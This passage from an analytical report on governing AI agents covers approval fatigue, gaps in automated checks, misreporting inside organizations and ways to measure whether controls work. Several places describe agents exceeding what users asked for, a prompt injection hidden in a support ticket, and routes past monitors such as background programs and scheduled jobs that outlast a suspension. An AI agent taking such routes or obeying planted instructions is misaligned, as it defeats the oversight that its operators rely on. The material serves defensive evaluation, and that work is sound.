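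Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did better, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with the short description. Half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. The studies differ in other ways too, but people may well check requests more carefully when they expect some to be unsafe.

Users also change their settings with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on another Anthropic study, which covered millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

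Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group. Either way, these users have replaced approval with monitoring, which may be reasonable for code they can restore.

### Four hundred requests a day

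Suppose the example company's agents make 400 requests for approval a day and one employee gives each of them 20 seconds:

400 × 20 seconds = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2 hours 13 minutes

That is over a quarter of an eight-hour day spent on decisions that are almost all routine. If each decision took 33 seconds, the time Hossain and colleagues' better-informed volunteers took, the total would be about 3 hours 40 minutes.

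The company could instead use a software filter to flag risky requests and let the rest proceed. Suppose four of the 400 daily requests are dangerous, and the filter flags three of them and 5% of the harmless ones. The employee then sees about 23 requests a day and can spend two minutes on each. The table covers 20 working days, in which the agents make 80 dangerous requests. It assumes that a hurried reviewer refuses 15% of the dangerous requests they see and an attentive one refuses 75%, which are close to the rates in Anthropic's test and in Hossain and colleagues' best condition.

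| Arrangement | Review time per day | Dangerous requests stopped, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, hurried reviewer | 2 h 13 min | 12 |
| Filter, reviewer still hurried | 8 min | 9 |
| Filter, attentive reviewer | 46 min | 45 |
| Filter, perfect reviewer | 46 min | 60 |

The filter helps only if the reviewer uses the time it saves to examine the remaining requests more carefully. If the reviewer goes through each one as quickly as before, the company stops fewer dangerous requests than it did without the filter, because 20 of the 80 now go through without anyone seeing them.

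A filter is likely to miss requests that look ordinary, such as one to send a file to an approved auditor. Anthropic tested an early version of its automatic check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check let through 17% of them. Usually it had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, it might treat a request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

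A stricter filter gives people more requests to review. The first stage of Anthropic's check, used alone, missed only 6.6% of those actions, but it flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. The full check flagged 0.4%. With 400 harmless requests a day, the first stage alone would raise 34 false alarms, and the full check about two.

Adding a person behind a filter may also achieve less than the company expects, because both can miss the same things. In Anthropic's test, the automatic check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers had refused only six of those 116, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. A reviewer with fewer prompts to read might do better.

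### Where approval can work

Human approval is most likely to protect a company when requests are rare, the stakes are high and someone can still undo a mistake. Suppose the support agent may propose refunds above €5,000 and does so twice a week. A manager who knows the customers can spend ten minutes on each, and the company waits a day before it pays. The manager has time to notice a wrong refund, a reason to look for one, and a day to reverse the approval. An employee who approves 400 emails a day has none of these advantages.

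A company can't reverse a wrong approval when the action can't be undone, so it needs more protection than one reviewer's attention. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that two people independently check high-stakes decisions. It also recommends limiting each reviewer's workload, letting reviewers halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and planting errors to test whether they are paying attention. According to the EDPS, an organization shouldn't deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

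Companies can also reduce the number of requests by deciding some questions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually approved these seven 40% of the time on average. The rate was 88% for a call to the airport but only 21% for a public post about the user's travels.

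Another group could set rules beforehand for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or require the assistant to ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an action beyond its task, they approved it 67% of the time. This group blocked less than the people who had to approve each action, but felt just as much in control. A company that writes "a person must approve" beside every risky action may be making the same mistake of postponing decisions until a moment when someone is likely to say yes. If it never wants customer lists to leave the company, it can forbid that and enforce the ban with an automatic check.

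Some companies are becoming less willing to change their live systems without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's August survey of 140 people. Among respondents whose organizations used autonomous agents, 56% said their organizations already allowed some such changes based on automated tests alone or were working towards it, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%.

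A change that large in one month calls for caution because VentureBeat surveyed different, self-selected readers each time, and only about 118 of the August respondents worked for organizations with autonomous agents. Even in a random sample of that size, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. But the drop also appeared among people with the final say on AI purchases, so the changing mix of respondents probably doesn't explain all of it.

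Anthropic moved the other way in the same month, when it replaced prompts with its automatic check as the default for many Claude Code users. The two trends are compatible, because a coding agent may ask permission hundreds of times a day, while a company can group its changes to a live system into a few releases and review each one properly. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Automated tests can also miss serious faults. In VentureBeat's survey, 61% of respondents whose organizations tested agents or other AI features before release said at least one had passed and then failed in front of customers.

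## Why the mistaken belief survives inside an organization

A company finds out when an AI feature fails in front of customers, but the example company may never learn that its support agent emailed the customer spreadsheet to a supplier. Managers then see a year without incidents and a set of favorable reports, just as they would if the policy were working.

### What a quiet year proves

Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that the mail check works, in which case there are no violations, or that it is failing, in which case there are three a year on average. Suppose also that violations follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If staff detect a share *d* of the violations, a failing check leads to an average of 3*d* reports a year, and the chance of a year without any is e^(−3d). A working check leads to no reports for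 certain. After a quiet year, the chance that the check is failing is therefore

P(failing | no reports) = 0.5 × e^(−3d) / (0.5 × e^(−3d) + 0.5 × 1)

If staff detect 10% of violations, e^(−0.3) is about 0.741, and the result is 0.741 / 1.741, or 43%. If they detect 90%, e^(−2.7) is about 0.067, and the result is 0.067 / 1.067, or 6%.

| Share of violations detected | Chance of a quiet year if the check is failing | Chance that it is failing after a quiet year |
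|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 74% | 43% |
| 50% | 22% | 18% |
| 90% | 7% | 6% |

A manager who believes that staff catch 90% of violations, when they actually catch 10%, will estimate a 6% chance of failure, but the evidence supports 43%. At 10% detection, nine years without a detected violation would justify only as much confidence as one such year at 90%. This assumes that the check and the agents stay the same throughout.

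Detection rates this low do occur. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) tested an AI assistant without access to official weather alerts. A hand count found 57 answers that implied calm conditions while an alert was active. An automated text search caught four of them, or 7%, a rate that would leave the manager with a 45% chance that the check is failing. The search also gave a misleading result for a proposed remedy, telling the assistant to disclose that it could not see alerts. According to the search, this instruction cut the failure rate from 21.7% to 5.8%. The hand count put the rate at 37.7% without the instruction and 44.9% with it.

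Safety engineers are familiar with the mistake of relying on a clean record. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), a catalogue of flaws in safety arguments, includes the claim that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights had no problems. A drone with a 1% chance of a serious fault on each flight has a 37% chance of completing 100 flights without one.

A year with no detected incidents can also make another one more likely. If the manager responds by assigning fewer people to read logs, and detection falls from 50% to 10%, the chance that a failing check goes another year with no detected incidents rises from 22% to 74%. A manager who pays for better detection instead will probably have more incidents to report, and may look worse than a colleague who never checks.

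### Reviews that could not have found the problem

The value of a favorable review depends on which problems the reviewer could have found. Yet it seems better than hearing nothing, because someone looked for problems. In 2017, the safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander used the term "probative blindness" for assurance activity that raises confidence but cannot reveal a problem.

Suppose the company's AI committee meets every quarter, reads the list of emails that the mail check blocked, and confirms that each block was correct. The committee can find legitimate emails that were blocked by mistake, but the list contains no email that got through, so the committee would reach the same conclusion whether or not agents were leaking data. A manager who thought at the start of the year that there was a 50% chance the check was failing should still think so after four such meetings, but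 four favorable reviews will probably make the manager more confident in the check.

A similar problem can affect a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that merely confirms what its writers already think. They see this danger with the most advanced AI models, because safety cases for them often rest on the developer's failure to find problems at the time of release. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because test planes don't crash. They accept that AI developers aren't trying to produce empty documents and that the tests are rigorous.

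Even useful safety activities can be misleading as evidence of safety. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish the activities an organization carries out to manage safety ("safety work") from the prevention of injury ("the safety of work"). Prevented injuries are extremely hard to measure, so organizations rely on evidence of the activities instead.

In AI governance, safety work would include training 900 employees, collecting 200 signed risk forms and holding four committee meetings. The safety of work would be the share of forbidden emails that the company stops. A report to the board can easily include the first three numbers but not the fourth, because nobody has measured it. The training may well have prevented some leaks, but the number of people trained doesn't show how many.

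Rae and Provan argue that safety work helps people make sense of an uncertain situation even when it fails to prevent injuries. Without such work, an organization also couldn't convince outsiders that it was doing enough to be allowed to operate. For these reasons, Rae and Provan don't conclude that organizations should drop it. Their explanation resembles the one for why companies adopt policies for outsiders, but here the people doing the work are part of the audience too.

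The blog post *smoke screen safety* lists the four kinds of safety work that this line of research distinguishes: affirming that safety matters, demonstrating it to outsiders, setting and following rules, and physically changing the workplace. The post rejects this scheme because it leaves out helping people deal with risk, which the post says safety should be about. For an AI agent, the four equivalents might be a speech about responsible AI, a completed customer questionnaire, a signed risk form, and the removal of the agent's permission to send mail, which is the only one that limits what the agent can do.

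Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on the first three kinds and struggled to get physical changes made. They often couldn't say what their own tasks were for, and their advice came second to line managers' goals. The study concerns workplace safety, so it is unclear whether AI governance staff spend their time the same way. But they face a similar obstacle, because the sales team can agree to a training course far more easily than to losing its agent's access to the customer database.

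### How bad news gets lost on its way up

Suppose an engineer discovers that the mail check ignores attachments and tells the team leader that it "fails on spreadsheets". The team leader reports "some gaps in file coverage" to the department head, who reports "improvements under way". The board then reads that email protection is in place. Nobody has lied outright, but the board now believes email is protected when attachments go unchecked.

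Most of the evidence on this comes from IT projects. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) identified about fifteen earlier studies of misreporting. In one of them, Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) used a sample of 56 project managers and a simulation model based partly on experts' opinions. They estimated that status reports on high-risk projects were biased 60% of the time, and that the bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. By that estimate, about 40% of these reports were too favorable and 20% too unfavorable.

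With so few managers, these are rough estimates, and governing agents isn't the same as running a software project. But even moderate bias matters when a report passes through several people. If three managers stand between the engineer and the board, and each independently passes on a bad finding without softening it 60% of the time, the board gets the original message in only

0.6³ ≈ 0.22

or 22% of cases.

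Other researchers have studied why people withhold bad news. In a series of laboratory experiments, participants read about a troubled IT project and said whether they would report its problems. Their willingness depended on factors including the organization's climate, how urgent the matter was, whether they were at fault, and whether they could shift the blame. People may be more willing to report problems on an imaginary project than on their own, but surveys of people on real projects also found that the workplace mattered. Respondents tended to misreport less if they thought their organization followed rules strictly, and more if they thought self-interest dominated there or if they had higher career aspirations. Interviews showed that even IT auditors, whose job is to find problems, sometimes hesitated to report them.

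Keil and colleagues studied nine IT projects in one US state, where an oversight board monitored large projects and could cut off their funding. They conducted 118 interviews with 95 people. When they chose the projects, the board rated eight as routine and one as needing attention, but the researchers found misreporting in eight of the nine.

On one project, managers reported delays without explaining them, and the vendor received half its budget after delivering a tenth of the functions. On another, managers reported unfinished work as complete and moved the rest into a "phase 2" and a "phase 3" without the auditors' knowledge, and the auditors gave the project little scrutiny. Staff on a third project answered only the questions the auditors asked, which they called "self-censoring". Bad news didn't always reach project teams from above, either. One executive received the auditors' warning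 letters about a project and never told the team.

Closer auditing sometimes made the reporting worse. Teams that thought the scrutiny was unfair became defensive, and the auditors took this for deception or incompetence and increased the scrutiny. But on the project with the half-spent budget, the threat of an outside audit led managers to change their reports. On the only project without misreporting, staff and auditors had agreed on what the reports should contain. Nine projects in one state are too few to show how often auditing makes reporting worse, but they suggest that an AI committee that humiliates the first team to admit a leak will hear about fewer leaks, even if the number of leaks doesn't fall.

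### Chief executives and security chiefs

If bad news doesn't reach chief executives, they should be more confident than the specialists below them. Surveys published in 2026 only partly support this. *AI Impact on Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026), from the insurer AXIS, reports on an October 2025 survey of 261 chief executives and 239 security chiefs in the US and UK, all at companies with at least 250 employees.

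| Answer | US chief executives | US security chiefs | UK chief executives | UK security chiefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI tools to help make security decisions | 82.6% | 83.0% | 49.6% | 37.0% |
| Company is readier than its peers for the risks of its own AI use | 65.9% | 57.1% | 53.7% | 44.9% |
| Company is prepared to contain a significant cyberattack | 94.9% | 92.9% | 70.7% | 81.9% |

AXIS reports a "modest trust gap", with 67.1% of chief executives and 58.6% of security chiefs trusting AI tools. There was no such gap in the US, so nearly all of it comes from the UK. British security chiefs were more confident than their chief executives about containing an attack, perhaps because they know about defenses that the chief executives have never seen.

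On the readiness question, which is the closest to the subject of AI policies, chief executives were 8.8 percentage points more confident than security chiefs in both countries. Reinsurance News reports combined figures for the two countries of 60.2% for chief executives and 50.6% for security chiefs. For random samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 1 to 18 points, so the gap is probably real but may be small.

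No more than half of all companies can be readier than the median company, which gives a rough check on the accuracy of the answers to this question. The security chiefs' 50.6% is close to that limit, and the chief executives' 60.2% exceeds it. On a related question, 84% of American respondents thought they would contain a major attack faster than their peers. The companies surveyed may be better than average, but that wouldn't explain why chief executives rated them higher than security chiefs did.

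Palmer (2026), in *75% CISOs Fear Executives Don’t Understand Cybersecurity Risks*, reports that over three-quarters of security leaders surveyed by the vendor MetaCompliance think board-level decision-makers are badly informed. This is security leaders' opinion of their superiors, and people who want a bigger budget have a reason to hold it.

Chief executives do worry about AI. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), they ranked AI vulnerabilities second among their security concerns, after fraud, while security chiefs ranked ransomware and supply chain disruption highest. EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) found that chief executives were more concerned about AI risks than other top executives were. But their concern doesn't mean they know which controls would reduce those risks.

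### EY's test of which controls executives would choose

In 2025, EY conducted an anonymous online survey of 975 senior executives in 21 countries. All of them had some responsibility for AI and worked at companies with more than a billion dollars in annual revenue. EY asked them to match appropriate controls to five AI-related risks. *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* reports that only 12% matched all five correctly.

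About a quarter of chief technology and information officers got everything right, the highest share of any group. The figure was 15% for chief AI and digital officers, 11% for chief risk officers, 6% for chief executive and operating officers, and 3% for chief marketing officers.

The 12% is the share of executives who chose the right control for all five risks, but EY (2025) words this more loosely in its press release, as 12% answering correctly "on average". A reader could easily take this to mean that executives chose the right control only 12% of the time. Their average score must have been higher unless everyone who missed one risk missed all five. If everyone else got four out of five, the average would be 82%. If every executive had the same independent chance of getting each risk right, that chance would be about 65%, because 0.65⁵ is about 0.12. On the same assumption, chief executives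 would be right about 57% of the time and technology chiefs about 76%, a much smaller relative gap than the one between 6% and a quarter.

The scores also depend on which answers EY counted as correct, and specialists can disagree about the best control for a risk. With 975 people across about ten roles, each role had roughly 100 respondents, so the one-point difference between chief risk officers and the average is within sampling error. A chief executive may not need to know the right control if the person choosing the controls does. The result for chief risk officers is more worrying, because other executives rely on them to know which controls suit which risks.

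EY argues that the lack of knowledge has consequences. Companies that had lost more than $10 million to AI risks had an average of 4.5 of 10 correct controls in place, compared with 6.4 at companies that had lost $1 million or less. But EY compared losses with controls, not with test scores, and larger companies may lose more because they use more AI.

The test still helps explain how overestimation survives. For example, an executive who doesn't know that a filter can miss reworded text has no reason to ask whether the company's filter does, and will probably be satisfied to hear that "a filter is in place".

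### Honest mistakes and reasons not to look

Two engineers may write the same report even if one doesn't know that the mail check ignores attachments and the other knows but keeps quiet. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) uses a mathematical model to separate these cases into error and bias. Error is a manager's failure to recognize a project's true status, and bias is the tendency to make the perceived status look better. In the model, distortion is their combined effect and depends heavily on bias.

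A better test will correct an engineer who is mistaken, but an engineer who knows the truth and is keeping quiet needs a safe way to speak. A false statement that began as a mistake can also stay in place after people learn it is wrong. The defense contractor MORSECORP's inflated score may have begun as an honest mistake, but the company left it on record long after a consultant had told it the real one.

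Managers can also stay sincere by not finding out whether their controls work. Suppose a customer asks the example company whether it prevents agents from sharing customer data. As long as nobody has tested the mail check, the salesperson can point to the policy and honestly answer yes. If a test revealed the fault, the company would have to choose between losing the sale and lying.

Insurance can have the same effect. In AXIS's survey, 94.0% of American and 68.4% of British respondents had cyber insurance. If an application form asks about known weaknesses, a manager who has never looked for any can truthfully report none. Once insured, the company also bears less of the cost of a leak, so it gains less from preventing one.

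Legal liability discourages companies from checking whether their AI policies work when a written finding could later serve as evidence against them. If a company discovers a fault in March and a leak happens in June, before anyone has fixed it, the customers' lawyer can show that the company knew. The deterrent is strongest where managers expect to find faults they can't afford to fix quickly.

These motives can outweigh the benefits of a test. Suppose the company is about to sign a large contract. Testing the mail check costs €5,000 and has a 40% chance of revealing a serious fault. Fixing the fault would cost €30,000, and telling the customer about it would cost €60,000 in lost business. If the fault exists and nobody finds it, the resulting leaks will cost the company €70,000 on average.

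Expected cost of testing: 5,000 + 0.4 × (30,000 + 60,000) = €41,000

Expected cost of not testing: 0.4 × 70,000 = €28,000

The company saves €13,000 by not testing, although the leaks cost more than twice as much as the repair. This calculation leaves out any harm to customers that the company doesn't have to pay for. If the customer agreed to keep the contract as long as the company repaired any fault within 60 days, the expected cost of testing would fall to €17,000, making it cheaper than not testing.

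The law can encourage organizations to check their own claims by penalizing ignorance. The False Claims Act, which the US government used against MORSECORP, treats deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge, so a contractor can't escape liability just by refusing to check. It also lets whistleblowers share in what the government recovers, which gives employees a reason to report problems their managers would rather not hear about. Insurers can have a similar effect by refusing to pay when a company's statements about its controls turn out to be false, provided the company expects them to check.

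A company's own rules can also discourage employees from reporting the agents they build. About a third of the companies in EY's 2025 survey prohibited employees from building their own AI agents, and 12% of those said they couldn't see whether employees were doing it anyway. An employee at such a company who reports a useful but risky agent they built also admits breaking the rule. If the company promised not to punish anyone who registered an agent within a month, it would probably learn of more agents, but it would have to forgive some people who had knowingly broken the rule.

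### Do executives believe what they tell surveys?

High confidence in a survey doesn't necessarily show that executives are mistaken, because some may express confidence out of loyalty, much as an employee tells a stranger that their company makes good products. Making the survey anonymous removes the fear of punishment, but people still want to speak well of their own work.

Other executives, when asked about their company's controls, may include ones that are only planned. EY found that companies had adopted seven of ten responsible AI measures on average, and that fewer than 2% had no plans to adopt the rest. Some survey questions are also about the future. In AXIS's survey, 88.4% of American chief executives were confident that AI would strengthen their defenses over the next three years.

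Loyalty alone can't explain the answers, because the same people are much more confident about some dangers than others. Across both roles, about 76% of AXIS's British respondents thought their company was prepared to contain a cyberattack tomorrow, but only 44% thought it was prepared to defend against AI-driven threats. The question about AI-driven threats offered a middle option, which probably accounts for some of the difference. But someone who only wanted to defend their company's reputation would have little reason to admit either weakness.

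Executives' decisions about money and staff are better evidence of what they believe. In AXIS's survey, 75.2% said they were likely to reduce their security staff because AI tools would make the work more productive. Doing so would be risky for anyone who privately doubted the tools. But these were intentions, and most respondents also expected their security budgets to grow, so they weren't planning to relax their security efforts.

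An insincere answer can still create a false belief in someone else. If a security chief tells the board out of loyalty that the company's AI agents are under control, the chief may know better, but the board will rely on that answer when it approves the next fifty agents.

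## Measurements that would show whether a policy works

A board that can see test results doesn't have to rely on a loyal answer from its security chief. The example company can measure each step from its rule about customer data to a blocked email.

| Step | Formula | Data source | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule has a control | Rules with a control in operation ÷ all rules | Policy and system settings | Counting controls that are only planned |
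| The company knows its agents | Listed agents ÷ estimated agents | Inventory, network logs, credential records | Ignoring agents that appear in no record |
| The check reaches their actions | Actions that went through the check ÷ all actions | Records the check doesn't produce | Using the check's own log as the total |
| The check is running | Hourly test messages blocked ÷ test messages sent | A scheduled test | Testing only in office hours |
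| The check works when it runs | Seeded violations blocked ÷ seeded violations that reached it | Unannounced tests | Repeating one easy case |
| Staff notice what gets through | Missed violations found within a day ÷ all missed violations | Test records and staff reports | Counting only the violations staff found |
| Staff can stop an agent | Time of the agent's last action − time of the order to stop | Independent activity records | Stopping the clock when someone presses the button |
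| Legitimate work continues | Legitimate actions blocked ÷ all legitimate actions | Replayed or sampled work | Dividing by blocked actions instead |

To fill in the top row, someone checks whether each rule in the policy has a control that would block or reveal a breach. If 14 of 40 rules have one, the result is 35%. This figure treats all rules as equally important, so the company should report separately on the few whose breach would do serious harm.

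### Estimating how many agents nobody has listed

An inventory can't show how many agents it omits. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later checking how many of a second catch are marked. Health researchers apply the same method to overlapping lists of patients, and a company can apply it to overlapping records of agents.

Suppose network logs reveal 120 agents, credential records reveal 90, and 60 appear in both. The credential records contain half of the agents in the network logs. If they also contain half of all the company's agents, the total is

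N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 120 × 90 / 60 = 180

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two lists and m is the number of matches. The company has seen 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different agents, so about 30 are in neither list.

With small numbers, statisticians often use the Chapman estimator, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. Here it gives a total of 179.5 agents, with an approximate 95% interval of 161 to 198, so between 11 and 48 agents would be in neither list. *Two-Way Capture-Recapture Methods with Emphasis on the Bootstrap* finds that this estimator can also be biased in small samples, and that intervals based on repeated resampling of the data can be more reliable.

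The method assumes that an agent's presence in one list doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. If agents in one list are more likely to be in the other, there are too many matches and the estimate is too low. HRDAG (2015), a group that estimates killings from incomplete lists of victims, points out that this can happen when both lists draw on the same sources. This would happen at the company if its security team used the credential records to decide which network traffic to examine. The estimate would be too high if the network logs mainly covered agents on the company's servers and the credential records mainly covered agents on cloud platforms, because there would be few matches.

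The estimate is also too low when both lists are likely to miss the same agents. The company in this table has 300 agents but would get the same totals as before.

| Where the agents run | Agents that exist | In network logs | In credential records | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company servers | 100 | 80 | 70 | 56 |
| Employees' laptops | 200 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 300 | 120 | 90 | 60 |

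The company would estimate 180 agents and miss the other 120. Separate calculations for servers and laptops would give the right answers, 100 and 200. But the laptop estimate is based on only four matches, and its 95% interval runs from about 60 to 280.

A third list, such as expense claims for AI subscriptions, would help because HRDAG uses three or more lists to estimate how strongly the lists depend on one another. Adding lists cannot account for agents that appear in no company record, such as those on employees' personal accounts.

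Mistakes in matching the lists also make the estimate less accurate. Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000), in *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, describe how wrong or mistyped details hide matches between lists of patients. Staff can also miss matches between lists of agents, because an agent often has different names in different systems. If they overlooked six of the 60 matches, the estimate would rise from 180 to 200.

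The company can test its search for agents more directly by asking employees in several departments to set up, say, 20 harmless agents without registering them. If the security team finds 12, it finds about 60% of similar agents.

### Counting the actions that bypass the check

The mail check's log contains only messages that went through the check, so coverage calculated from it will always be 100%. The company needs a total from somewhere else. Suppose the mail server delivered 50,000 messages from agents' accounts in a month, and 30,000 of them also appear in the check's log. The check also blocked 500 messages, which never reached the server, so they belong in both the numerator and the denominator:

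(30,000 + 500) / (50,000 + 500) ≈ 60%

The mail server's records omit data that left through shared folders or calendar invitations. The company can get a fuller count from the records of the operating system's kernel, the core software through which programs open files and network connections. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) describes a tool that compares a control's records with the kernel's. The tool classifies each action as checked, bypassed (no control checked it) or prevented (something other than the policy, such as a closed network connection, stopped it).

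Toyoda and colleagues list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can have an effect. The simplest kind of gateway, which sits between the agent and its tools, checks only one of them. Five routes bypass every arrangement they considered except a control in the kernel. For example, an agent can start a background program that keeps running after the check has approved the original action.

These results measure shares of routes rather than actions, so a gateway that covers one route may still check most of what an agent does if the agent rarely uses the others. The tool's standard test actions cover only four of the 15 routes, so the findings on the other 11 come from analyzing the designs. Kernel records can show that an agent opened an outside connection without a check, but they don't show the content of the message, such as whether it was a customer list or a weather query.

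Coverage shows only that a check was present. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) separates mediation, in which the system observes and evaluates an action, from enforcement, in which it blocks or changes the action. Coverage could be 100% even if the check approved every action.

The log may also be incomplete. Many systems protect logs with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. But if the newest entries disappear, the remaining chain still looks intact. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested for missing decisions in Oathpost, Shaw's own system for governing agents. The test program kept its own list of requests and compared it with the log after crashes and other faults. In 70 runs with almost 156,000 requests, no decision was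 missing. When Shaw weakened the database settings, crashes erased seven decisions over five runs, and every chain still passed verification.

The log also contained 287 decisions on requests that never got an answer. An entry therefore shows that the system made a decision, but not that the agent acted on it. These results come from one system on one laptop, but any company can compare its log with a list it keeps elsewhere.

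### Testing the check with deliberate violations

To find out whether the check works, someone has to try to get forbidden messages past it. The tester can create fictitious customers, put their details in the database, and try to send those details to an outside address that the company controls.

The tester can do this in two ways. Sending the message through the agent's account and tools, without involving the AI model, tests the check alone. Giving the agent a task that is likely to lead it to break the rule tests the whole system. If the model refuses in eight of ten such tests, only two violations have reached the check, and the company shouldn't count all ten tests as successes for it.

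Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If the check's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is just under 1%, which is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. The general shortcut is called the rule of three:

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / number of tests without a failure

The limit applies only to cases like those tested, so testing 300 spreadsheets doesn't show how the check handles screenshots. The tests must also be independent. If the tester sends 30 different messages ten times each, and the check always treats identical messages the same way, the company has run only 30 independent tests, and the limit is about 10%.

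Testers should vary the file type, wording, recipient and tool. They should also test sequences of actions. Kaptein and colleagues describe one in which an agent reads a support ticket containing hidden instructions and follows them by disclosing account data.

Automatically generated tests can find faults that people don't think of. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, applied the same policy at four places in Oathpost where a check can sit. The hand-written tests found no difference among the four. But 1,360 generated tests revealed that the check at one of these places never consulted the policy when a request contained a whole number of about nine quadrillion or more. In sessions set to let actions through when no decision was available, the forbidden action went ahead, and only a counter recorded the failure.

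Shaw also checked the tests by deliberately introducing faults. In 217 cases, the fault removed part of the request before it reached the policy. In 97 of these, the final decision was the same, so only comparing the recorded request with the original revealed the fault. Similarly, the company's check might block a test spreadsheet because the recipient is an outsider, while its log shows no attachment. The test would count as a success even though the check can't detect attachments.

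Some failures come from the information a check receives. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) gives an upper limit on the probability that a system allows an unsafe action:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(wrong facts) + P(unsafe action allowed, given correct facts)

If data labels are wrong in 4% of cases and the check makes mistakes in 1% of the cases where the labels are right, the total error rate is at most 5%. Improving the check's logic would remove at most one of those five percentage points, so the company should also have someone inspect a random sample of its labels.

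### Time to detect, time to stop and wrong blocks

Time to detect is the time between a violation and someone noticing it. The usual average leaves out violations that nobody notices. If staff find six of ten planted violations after two hours on average and never find the other four, reporting an average of two hours makes detection look much better than it is. It would be harder to misread a report that staff found six of the ten within a day.

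Time to stop should be measured up to the agent's last action, including any it scheduled before it was suspended. Suppose an employee suspends an agent at 10 a.m., but the agent has already scheduled a program to send a file at midnight. The suspension takes effect within seconds, but the file still goes out 14 hours later. A drill should therefore include scheduled jobs, background programs and helper agents.

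The rate of wrong blocks depends on the denominator. In an earlier example, the check wrongly blocked 40 of 2,000 legitimate emails and correctly blocked nine forbidden ones. Statisticians usually define the false positive rate as the share of legitimate cases blocked, which is 2% here. *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) defines it as the share of positive reports that were wrong, which is 40 of 49, or 82%. A report that gives only "the false positive rate" could mean either. Both figures are useful, because the first shows how much work the check disrupts and the second shows how seriously staff can take an alert.

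### Scoring what people expected

These measurements show how much protection the company has, but not how much its managers overestimate it. To measure the overestimate, the company has to record what people believe before they see the results. Each control's owner can state the probability that the control will pass a test whose pass mark somebody else has set.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of the predictions. It is the average squared difference between each prediction and the result, with a pass counted as 1 and a failure as 0. A perfect score is 0, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.25.

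| Control and what it must do | Predicted chance of passing | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail check: block 95% of seeded violations | 95% | Failed | 0.9025 |
| Agent search: find 18 of 20 planted agents | 90% | Failed | 0.8100 |
| Suspension: stop an agent within five minutes | 80% | Passed | 0.0400 |
| Alerts: reach the agent's owner within an hour | 90% | Passed | 0.0100 |
| Credentials: refuse the keys of ended projects | 70% | Passed | 0.0900 |

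The squared errors add up to 1.8525, so the Brier score is about 0.37. The owners would have done better by answering 50% every time.

The Brier score doesn't show whether people were too optimistic or too pessimistic, so the company also needs the average prediction and the pass rate. Here they are 85% and 60%, an overestimate of 25 percentage points. But five controls are too few to establish that the owners are overconfident. If every stated probability were right and the results were independent, two or more controls would still fail about 16% of the time. The same gap across 50 controls would almost never occur by chance.

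Owners get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an owner thinks a control has a 70% chance of passing, predicting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while predicting 100% gives 0.30, and lower scores are better. But an owner may accept a worse score if a low prediction would endanger a budget or a promotion, so managers shouldn't punish people for low predictions.

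Board members should make predictions too, because they may be much more confident than the owners. The most useful prediction is the share of all attempted violations the company would stop, because it can be compared directly with the share stopped in testing.

### What existing practice offers

Companies don't need to invent a measurement program from scratch. The guide by Schroeder and colleagues, which NIST published as SP 800-55, divides security measures into four types. For the example company, they might be:

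- **Implementation** (how far the company has put a control in place): the share of agents connected to the mail check.
- **Effectiveness** (how well the control works): the share of seeded violations it blocks.
- **Efficiency** (how quickly the control gives useful results and people respond): the time to detect a leak or stop an agent.
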